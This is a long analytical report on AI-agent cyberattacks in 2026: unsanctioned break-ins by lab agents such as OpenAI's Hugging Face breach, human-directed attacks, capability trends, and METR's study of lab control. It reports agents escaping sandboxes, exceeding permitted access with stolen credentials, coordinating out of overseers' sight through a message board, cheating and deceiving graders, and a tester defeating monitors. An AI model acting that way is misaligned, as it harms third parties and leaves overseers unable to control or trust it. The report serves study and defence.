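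Two more reports came out in October. The security vendor TrendAI analysed three campaigns, including one that used a tool with 44 agents against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). The programming platform OpenCode reported a break-in that affected 1.4 per cent of its users, some of whom reportedly lost as much as $1,700. Its founder described 48 hours of non-stop attacks, which Forlini attributes to an autonomous model.

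The headline of Forlini's article refers to "a growing wave of cyber attacks", which the article supports with the Norforge and OpenCode cases and the judgement of academics. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Forlini that autonomous attacks were becoming more common because the tools had become "meaningfully better" over the past year or so. Her explanation is plausible, and she has no obvious commercial interest in it, but it is not a measurement of how often attacks occur.

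The security vendors Norforge and TrendAI benefit when customers fear attacks by agents, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic benefits when its bans look effective, and its chief executive has argued that open-weight models, which compete with Claude, increase the risk of devastating cyberattacks. These interests don't make the cases false, and a named list of victims is much harder to exaggerate than a general warning about a wave of attacks. But vendors have little reason to report that a month had few attacks, so the number of their reports is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

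The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* on 20 November 2026. The report lists agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input among "emerging trends". Its summary gives two examples, both from industry reporting. In one, from February, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into poorly protected devices. In the other, from June, attackers used agents to test malicious code against security products.

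Neither example illustrates the trend well, because the summary does not describe the February attacker's tools as agents, and the June agents were working in test environments. The GAO's wider review drew on interviews and a meeting of experts, who may have known of better cases. But the GAO's assessment does not independently confirm the vendors' figures, because its examples come from the same industry.

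The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that AI could give either attackers or defenders a considerable advantage but that the effect is hard to measure. The National Academies added, when they announced the study in June, that AI's hacking abilities were developing faster than anyone's ability to evaluate them.

Human-directed attacks by agents have still very probably increased. One person's agents breaking into more than 100 companies would have been hard to reconcile with the expert assessment at the start of the year. When the starting number is close to zero, a few solid cases are enough to establish a rise, but not how steep it is or whether such attacks make up more than a tiny share of all hacking.

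### What incident databases count

Incident databases are one obvious place to look for a trend. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles about actual and potential harm from AI. The monitor uses AI to write a summary of each event and an explanation of why it qualifies.

The monitor has at least two entries for Meta's single break-in, both dated 6 August. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes unauthorised access and changes to the victim's system. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred and calls the same event an "attempted" cyberattack. A tally of entries would therefore count the break-in twice, and whether it belongs in a tally of harmful attacks depends on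 which entry is used.

A database can also mistakenly count several attacks as one. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* is a single entry covering break-ins at three organisations, and it is dated a month after Anthropic's announcement. A chart based on entry dates would show these spring and early summer attacks at the end of August.

Better software could merge the duplicates and correct the dates, but the database would still lack incidents that no newspaper has reported. Google's three break-ins, for example, were not public until September. Such a monitor is useful for finding articles and seeing which kinds of harm get attention, but a rise in its entries may reflect more attacks, more journalists covering the subject, or one lab's decision to search its logs.

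### What data would settle the question

To show whether unsanctioned attacks are becoming more frequent, each lab would need to publish monthly figures by the date of the activity, using one definition that includes failed attempts. It would also need to publish the number of agent runs, broken down by model, type of task, internet access and safeguards. Without those run counts, a lab that doubled its testing would look twice as dangerous even if its agents behaved as before.

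The labs would also have to measure how many incidents their searches miss. They could plant made-up attack transcripts among real transcripts and see what share the search finds. If a lab's search found half the planted cases one year and nearly all the next, the number of attacks it recorded could almost double even if agents attacked no more often.

If Anthropic reviewed another 141,006 comparable runs and found 12 attacks instead of six, that would be weak evidence of a real increase, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. A lab would need roughly 540,000 comparable runs in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling from Anthropic's July rate by the usual statistical standard. It would need more if the same model attacked repeatedly on the same test. Frontier labs run agents on this scale, so the lack of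 consistent records that outsiders can check is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data.

Human-directed attacks need a different method because criminals don't publish their logs. Researchers could keep a fixed set of decoy computers online and count how many intruders behave like agents each month. The decoys would miss attacks on carefully chosen victims, and researchers couldn't always tell an agent from an ordinary automated script. But the counts wouldn't be affected by changes in the number of decoys or by vendors choosing which attacks to report.

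## Why do experts expect more of them?

No lab has published the figures needed to show a trend, so people who expect more attacks argue from causes. Models are getting better at long attacks, and companies are running more agents for longer. Open-weight models will soon give criminals similar capabilities. Competition between labs also discourages caution. The evidence is much stronger for some of these premises than for others, and some are more relevant to human-directed attacks than to unsanctioned ones.

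### Who predicts what

On 21 July OpenAI wrote that it expected intrusions like the one at Hugging Face to become "more commonplace" as models with strong hacking skills spread. It gave no rate or date. The prediction covers any intrusion by an AI agent, no matter who sent the agent.

The signatories of OpenAI's open letter of 27 August, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, go further. They predict that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" "in the coming months", and see only "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed besides OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, and takes the letter to mean that organisations have only months to prepare. However, the signatories don't say when the window will close. They seem to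 mean mainly human attackers, since they ask governments to "impose costs on attackers", which would make little sense against an AI agent that strayed from a test.

Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety is more worried about who will be attacked next. If a company as well secured as Hugging Face could not defend itself, he asked ABC News, "what about a rural hospital or energy grid"?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside researchers who studied the OpenAI case, fears that attacks will become worse as well as more frequent. Patel (2026) published an interview with her, *Ajeya Cotra*, under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." The line implies that later attacks may be more severe and come with less notice. Her particular worry is a rogue deployment inside an AI company, which would have serious consequences but barely change a count of attacks.

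The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees agents that never stop as the next big danger, according to Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026). *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI, quotes the central forecast of CNAS's report, *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." No such agent has appeared in the disclosed incidents, where the agents were pursuing tasks that people had set, so the past record can neither support nor refute this forecast.

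Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the most definite date. In a September essay, he wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). That would be between March and September 2027. He was describing a possibility, so he would not be proved wrong if no takeover happened in 2027.

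Some signatories, including OpenAI, sell AI for security work and gain if customers believe the letter. But OpenAI and Anthropic are warning about a danger that their own models have already caused, which is awkward for them to advertise. Readers can also check the premises without relying on the forecasters.

### Are models getting better at long attacks?

AISI has the longest public record on this, based partly on a set of self-contained hacking tasks. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, and a model's "time horizon" as the task length at which the model still succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

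In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend, partly because it had run out of hard tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only a few of the six longest have timings from real people.

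AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The cap makes the models look less capable than they are, but without it they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The earlier trend looks fairly robust. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's separate data on software tasks imply 4.2 months.

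AISI's cyber ranges are closer to a real attack, because the model has to plan a route through a whole simulated network and recover from its mistakes. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Range | Result published | Network | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Small, weakly defended, with a planted route | Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
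| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Small and undefended, with industrial equipment | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 1 December 2026 | Stronger security controls, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. Less than eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range, in every completed run. AISI had spent five months building and securing the range and expected it to last, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI says they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

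Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that comparing the five hours with AISI's five months of work is misleading, because the model was passing a test and AISI was building one.

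The result has other limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. Its network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, similar to that of an attacker already inside the network. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also consistent with a failure rate of about one in five. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can do more than the range required.

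Irregular, the company whose test environments let several labs' models onto the internet, found a similar jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 27 per cent for Sol to 59 per cent for Astra on a suite that tests attacks from start to finish. On another suite, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. The difficulty labels deserve little weight, because Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, but Astra improved on Sol at every level except the top, where neither model solved any challenges.

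OpenAI's own ratings have risen too. The company rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either develop working zero-day attacks on many well-protected critical systems or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, and in August it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. By mid-November it had rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical. AISI says its results support that rating.

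So the premise about capability holds, but its implications for unsanctioned attacks are less certain. A more skilled agent that strays outside its task will break into systems more often and do more once inside. But it will also get stuck less often on a given task, and most of the summer's agents attacked only after getting stuck. Whether the two effects cancel out depends on how quickly people give the new models harder work. Skill also wasn't the limiting factor in several of the early cases, since Anthropic's models got into real companies through weak passwords.

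### More agents, running for longer

The evidence here is mostly descriptive. In March, advising a US government body on the security of agents, CNAS wrote in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) that agents used to finish their tasks quickly, with people closely involved, but that "extended autonomous operations and sprawling agent-to-agent interactions are increasingly common". CNAS gave no count to support this, but its description fits what OpenAI's agents did four months later.

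There are good economic reasons to expect more autonomous AI cyberattacks. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on its earlier cyber ranges and found that performance would probably still improve beyond that, especially for recent models. Customers who want the best results therefore have a reason to let agents run longer. The same work is also getting cheaper. Solving Zero Energy cost about two fifths as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra, and a company that pays less per run can afford more runs.

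The length of agents' runs matters as much as their number. Irregular's incidents often began hundreds of steps into a run, and OpenAI's agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox. If an agent had the same small chance of overstepping at every step, a run ten times as long would carry nearly ten times the risk, and a lab that counted only its runs would miss that increase.

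Most agents, however, write software, answer customers or search for information rather than look for security flaws, and they usually run with the filters on. How often these agents attack anything is the most important unknown in the forecast, because they make up most of the growth.

### When criminals get similar models

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched an Anthropic model from February on the short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on the ranges.

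AISI warned at the time that open-weight models might not repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made, but they have since done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performs about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months later, in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

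If the gap stays between 4 and 7 months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive between about March and June 2027. This extrapolates from a few models, and AISI makes no such prediction, but it is a rough estimate of how long the "limited window" in the open letter would last.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. At the prices AISI used in July, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

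This is the best-supported reason to expect more human-directed attacks. The hacker who hit more than 1,200 websites in September was already using DeepSeek's models alongside Claude Code.

Kimi's hacking skill is weaker support for a rise in unsanctioned attacks. Kimi is roughly as skilled as Mythos 5, but that isn't evidence that it is as willing to leave its task. But if it attacked a stranger while working for an ordinary user, no lab would hold the transcript, so the case might never become public.

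### Does competition discourage caution?

Analysts told ABC News that a race for the most powerful model increases the danger. One possible reason is that a lab loses a month to its rivals if it spends that month sealing off its test machines, while people outside the lab suffer much of the harm from an accident.

OpenAI's conduct since July supports both sides. It said publicly that it was tightening its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and in early August it said it would pause some testing of Astra after internal results showed large advances in hacking. Yet by mid-November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, it had launched models that met its own highest level of cyber risk. It tightened the safeguards on them and reserved the more permissive version for vetted security users.

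Amodei's essay called for the whole industry to slow its development of AI. This is some evidence of competitive pressure, because a chief executive would have less reason to ask this of everyone if he believed his company could slow down alone without much disadvantage.

But competition doesn't explain everything that went wrong. AISI sells no models and has no competitors, yet it left its agents with open internet access for too long. The summer's carelessness may have come as much from habits formed when models were weak as from rushing.

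Competition also matters because it increases the number of developers. The newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that even a good method for giving models the right aims could not simply "be imposed on every AI company operating on Earth". It therefore expects capable, poorly aligned agents to exist whatever the careful labs do, and to work in swarms as OpenAI's did. It argues that any agent with a long-term goal has a reason to keep its computing power, money and credentials, since losing them would make the goal harder to achieve. The disclosed cases offer limited support for this, since OpenAI's agents did collect credentials and rebuild lost access, but they did so for a test.

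### Multiplying runs by the rate

A simpler version of the formula for total attacks shows how the premises fit together:

expected incidents = number of runs × incidents per run

At Anthropic's July rate of 4.3 incidents per 100,000 runs, a million such runs would produce about 43 incidents. If the number of runs then tripled while the rate per run halved, the total would still rise by half, to about 64.

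This is an illustration, not a forecast. Anthropic's figure comes from tests in which its models could have reached the internet, so multiplying it by the number of agent runs worldwide would not give a reliable estimate. The figure itself is also uncertain, and its plausible range would give 16 to 93 incidents in the first million runs.

Under the formula, the total number of attacks stays level only if the rate falls by the same factor as the number of runs grows. If runs tripled every year, labs would have to cut the rate by two thirds every year. People who expect more attacks think labs will fail to keep that up. Their opponents need to believe only that the rate can fall very fast, not that agents will become rare, and there are some grounds for thinking it can.

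### What could bend the curve

The largest known drop in the rate was between two Anthropic models. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code about 200 times less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. A drop that large would outweigh a hundredfold increase in the number of runs, if it carried over to real work and wasn't just the result of the newer model being more suspicious of tests.

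New models also don't always improve. In the same challenges, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code more than four times as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although it usually noticed that its tool results were made up. The overall rate of such attempts depends on all the models in use, so it can rise even if one lab eliminates them in its own model. For example, suppose two models start with the same rate and each account for half of all runs. If one model's rate falls to zero and the other's quadruples, the average doubles.

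Sceptics put more weight on the test set-ups. "The security of those sandboxes was extremely lax," the computing professor Vishal Misra told Ortutay, and he thinks the agents did what their makers trained them to do. Arun Sundararajan takes a similar view. If they are right, the early cases were a burst of accidents with an easy remedy, and the experts who forecast more have mistaken them for the start of a trend.

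The record gives them considerable support. At least nine of the known break-ins came from one supplier's test environments, and sealing those environments should prevent more cases of that kind.

But sealing environments better can't prevent accidents when an agent needs the internet to do its job. The OpenAI agent that got into the Australian Medicare site was researching public spending, and the agents that took over the German wiki appear to have been doing web research. Customers buy agents to do this kind of work. Sealed environments also have to contain the models inside them, which Zero Energy suggests is getting harder. The sceptics' explanation is therefore a good reason to expect fewer accidents like those Anthropic and Meta disclosed, but a much weaker reason to expect fewer accidents overall.

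One can also agree with their view of the agents and still be worried. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) says the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software like a person, but also reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down.

Closed models may become harder to misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with forbidden hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Refusals will matter less as criminals gain access to similarly capable open-weight models, and they offer no protection when labs test models with the safeguards off.

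Better defence by the targets could reduce the number of attacks that succeed, though it would not reduce the number of attempts. If attempts doubled while defenders cut the success rate by 60 per cent, break-ins would fall by a fifth.

AI already helps defenders as well as attackers, as it did at Hugging Face in July. The company read the attackers' log with GLM-5.2, which AISI then judged the most capable open-weight model for hacking. A rule that kept criminals from getting such models would also have stopped Hugging Face from using this one. OpenAI has since given the company access to its own models for defensive work.

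The open letter's signatories want defenders to use this advantage while it lasts. They ask every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses as urgently as it would handle a live incident, using cheaper models to search widely and the most capable ones for the hardest problems. They ask security companies to test defences continuously against frontier models. They also want governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack the staff or money, and AI companies to provide access, funding and practical help. According to TechInformed, the letter contains no deadlines or binding commitments.

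Fixing a flaw after it is found can also be slow. A software company can often issue a patch within days, but a hospital may be unable to install it without interrupting care, and the signatories concede that some systems will need other protections instead. Attackers can use the same models to look for the flaws that remain, which is why Hausenloy worries about the places where patching is slowest.

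The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks organisations should act now. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on the day of the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh argues that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Zero Energy already followed many of the standard practices that such advice recommends, but it was still compromised in every completed run. It had no one to notice the intruder and respond. AISI said in May that it was working on ranges with active defences, and results from those would show how much such defences can slow the models down.

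## Can the labs control the models they have now?

Forecasts of more attacks assume that labs won't soon get much better at controlling their agents. How well they control them now depends on where the agents are running. Control inside the labs looked poor in the spring and summer of 2026, when agents repeatedly exceeded their permitted limits and continued for hours or days before anyone stopped them. Released products have a much better record on unsanctioned attacks, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

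### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's agents began using Artifactory, the package intermediary, in unintended ways almost three months before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the first file they left in Artifactory to 20 April. In May they started leaving one another notes. On 13 May an agent searched Hugging Face for a missing file using a stranger's leaked credential.

On 26 May agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. The same day, other agents working on unrelated research went online through a service that OpenAI provided for fetching web pages. They used leaked credentials for other people's Hugging Face accounts to create a repository, then built a relay there that let them reach other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the breach more than six weeks later, in July, when its agents got into Hugging Face's own systems.

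Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day a security tool detected systematic probing of machines on the research network. Responders traced the probing to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

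This missed warning is the hardest to excuse. The detection worked, and the responders understood what the agents were doing two weeks before the breach, but they made the wrong decision. Mistaking the alert for noise would have been easier to excuse, because probing is normal in a hacking test.

The agents kept control of Artifactory until their own traffic crashed it late on 4 July. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then built a new copy of the server, withdrew the shared password that agents had used, blocked the routes it knew they had exploited and limited what they could ask the server to do. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and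 just after midnight agents were online again.

The repairs OpenAI lists for those two days were all to the server. None changed the agents or the test, so agents went back to the same unsolved tasks and looked for another flaw.

OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered. One team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June, but the information didn't reach the people who could have delayed the restart.

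OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight is a fair excuse for overlooking a few stray files in April but a poor one for the restart, because OpenAI knew by then that it had lost a server.

### The months in which Anthropic saw nothing

Anthropic received no alerts about its cases. The April cases went unnoticed in its logs until July, and the January case until August. Anthropic found the January case only because staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the first search had missed.

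Each attack run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that checked the logs every few hours could have interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring would have helped expose the problem sooner.

Anthropic's checks before release also failed to predict the behaviour, although they had found milder versions. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for user credentials in ways that Anthropic considered reckless. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, then later reasoned its way into doing it. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

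Better monitoring would therefore have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI. In June, OpenAI mainly needed someone with the authority and willingness to act on what its monitoring had found.

### What METR found inside four labs

METR examined the labs' control of their agents before any of these attacks became public. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR combined this with its own tests and published research. Its central question was whether agents inside the labs had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

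METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments but "did not have the means to make them highly robust". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, gives an example in *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing across four runs.

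The motive METR mainly had in mind was a stronger form of cheating. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. An agent running out of computing budget has a similar reason to take more than its share. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

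To study what opportunity a hostile model would have, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one. He disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But Rein could plan in private, while a model on a hard task has to do much of its planning in written reasoning that the company can read. METR thinks Anthropic would have caught Rein almost immediately if it had monitored his notes the same way.

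According to Wiblin, Rein estimates that the monitoring could easily miss any particular hostile action, but that a model would need many of them to achieve anything meaningful, and Anthropic would catch it within days or, at most, weeks. Rein also compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models could barely tell them apart. Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses as people find them.

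OpenAI staff launched the July agents, so the agents were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense. But their case fits METR's distinction between starting a rogue deployment and surviving a determined response. When OpenAI finally made stopping the agents a priority, in the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages.

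The incident also exposes a weakness in Rein's estimate. Catching a hostile model within days or weeks helps only if the company then stops it, and in June OpenAI's staff found the misbehaviour but let the run continue. The July agents weren't even trying hard to hide from people. OpenAI found that they wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated graders and showed little sign of trying to mislead human reviewers.

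### How far the four-lab study can be trusted

METR is unusually frank about the exercise's limits. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without public notice. Companies could also have such information removed or anonymized, and METR disclosed this only when it judged the change highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It still stands by its conclusions, and no company had a right to approve the public report.

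METR also tried not to encourage comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which of the four had the weakest control. Anthropic's weaknesses are the best documented because it let Rein attack its monitoring, so the fuller documentation isn't evidence that it had more weaknesses than the others.

METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. No second report on the four labs seems to have appeared by early December. METR has instead published narrower reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own assessment from August.

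One of these, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. That review concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, so it offers little evidence on whether agents stay within bounds. The best independent comparison across labs is therefore about nine months old and covers models older than those behind most of the known attacks.

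### The case that control is largely adequate

In the Hugging Face attack, AISI's test and all four of Anthropic's incidents, including the one from January, testers had deliberately switched off the filters and told the models to hack something. Every incident in the earlier comparison table happened during a lab's or tester's own work rather than in a customer's session. A failed test environment is evidence of a problem with that environment, but it does not show that the products on sale are out of control.

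OpenAI and Anthropic have since checked whether their safeguards would have prevented the attacks. The table gives the results they report.

| Safeguard | Tested on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the standing instructions and software of its products | A new test based on ExploitGym | Tendency to compromise off-limits infrastructure could fall to under 1% of its previous level |
| OpenAI: a second model that reviews risky actions | A set of runs from the Hugging Face attack | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run |
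| OpenAI: its current monitoring of written reasoning | The Hugging Face attack | Would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5's filters against hacking | Its three main incidents | Would have blocked all three |
| Anthropic: filters in Claude Code's automatic mode | The same three incidents | Would have blocked two |
| Anthropic: new live monitors that can block actions | The behaviour in its incidents | Caught it reliably |
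| Anthropic: new monitors that review written reasoning afterwards | Its incidents | Missed the Mythos 5 case, caught the others |

Anthropic also argues in its August assessment that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from its own internal use, which supports the view that released models are better controlled than internal ones. But the argument covers only catastrophes, and a lab could be right that one is unlikely and still have agents that break into a company every few months.

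Johnson cites security specialists who make a broader argument. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, says companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. He accepts that this will reduce speed and capability somewhat, a trade-off familiar to security teams. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the break-ins seriously but objects to people using them as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments".

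Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that such models need extremely expensive machines that are found almost only in data centres. He put the chance of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves out and running elsewhere at zero.

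Ciaran Martin also rejects Dario Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents might soon be able to take over the internet. He calls it "not a credible warning" because Amodei does not explain how the attack would work, how the swarm would keep running or how it would escape the police.

### How much the safeguard tests prove

The labs chose or built most of these tests after the attacks, using the cases they already knew about. A filter that blocks three known attacks may miss a fourth that works differently. Anthropic's new reasoning monitors target the kind of recklessness seen in its incidents, but its own results show that they still missed the Mythos 5 case, which worries the company most. The model's biased reasoning that everything was simulated also misled the monitor, so it found no real harm to report.

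OpenAI's hundredfold figure also calls for caution. In one part of its report, OpenAI attributes the drop to the instructions and software of ChatGPT, and in another to those of Codex, its programming agent. It says the tendency "can" drop this far, which suggests a best case rather than an average. The baseline is the short, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models. The result is still encouraging, because it suggests that measures that take fairly little effort can greatly change how agents behave. But Wijk and colleagues did not check the figure, because their agreement excluded the claims in OpenAI's report.

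Even a real hundredfold drop would have left about seven of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a single agent uploaded the dataset that opened the way into the company's systems. The drop might have weakened the attack more than a hundredfold, though, because the agents depended so much on one another's discoveries.

The earlier alert might not have protected both victims. Agents first extracted information from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so "more than a day before" means some time before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been on the internet for two days and had taken control of the Modal customer's container. OpenAI does not say exactly when the hypothetical alert would have come. An alert on 8 July might have saved both victims, but one late on 9 July would have been too late for the Modal customer.

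OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with this claim. A monitor that raised an alert about every hacking test would have caught the attack too, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it. An alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had stopped the run, which OpenAI's staff had declined to do two weeks earlier. The company has since changed its rules to say that staff should pause a run when they cannot quickly rule out a real problem, and that change may matter more than the improved monitor.

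The specialists' argument is strong, but it supports the labs less than it first appears to. Hartman is describing what companies could do. If established security practice would have prevented these attacks, the labs failed to apply it. The experts Johnson interviewed also questioned how OpenAI and Anthropic contain their models. They disagree with the pessimists mainly about whether good control is achievable, and much less about whether the labs had it last summer.

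Tait's point holds for a model that tries to copy itself to ordinary computers. It doesn't apply to a rogue deployment inside a lab, where the expensive machines are. OpenAI's agents also didn't need to copy their model, which stayed on OpenAI's computers while the agents operated Hugging Face's machines remotely.

### Released models and models inside the lab

The labs' control over their models varies widely, so the five questions posed at the start need separate answers for products and for models inside the lab.

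A lab has limited power to contain its models once customers are using them. An agent works with whatever access its customer gives it, and according to Wiblin, most people at technology companies who use agents let them inherit all their own permissions without asking for approval. The lab has to rely on its filters and the model's training. It should do better with models it runs internally, because it controls the whole environment, but OpenAI's sandbox failed repeatedly, and Anthropic did not know that some of its tests were connected to the internet.

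Labs seem to guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, more carefully. As of May, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights. Google planned a similar rule, and Meta had given no public sign of one. Such a rule makes it harder for a model to steal a copy of itself, but it would not have stopped any of the attacks disclosed so far.

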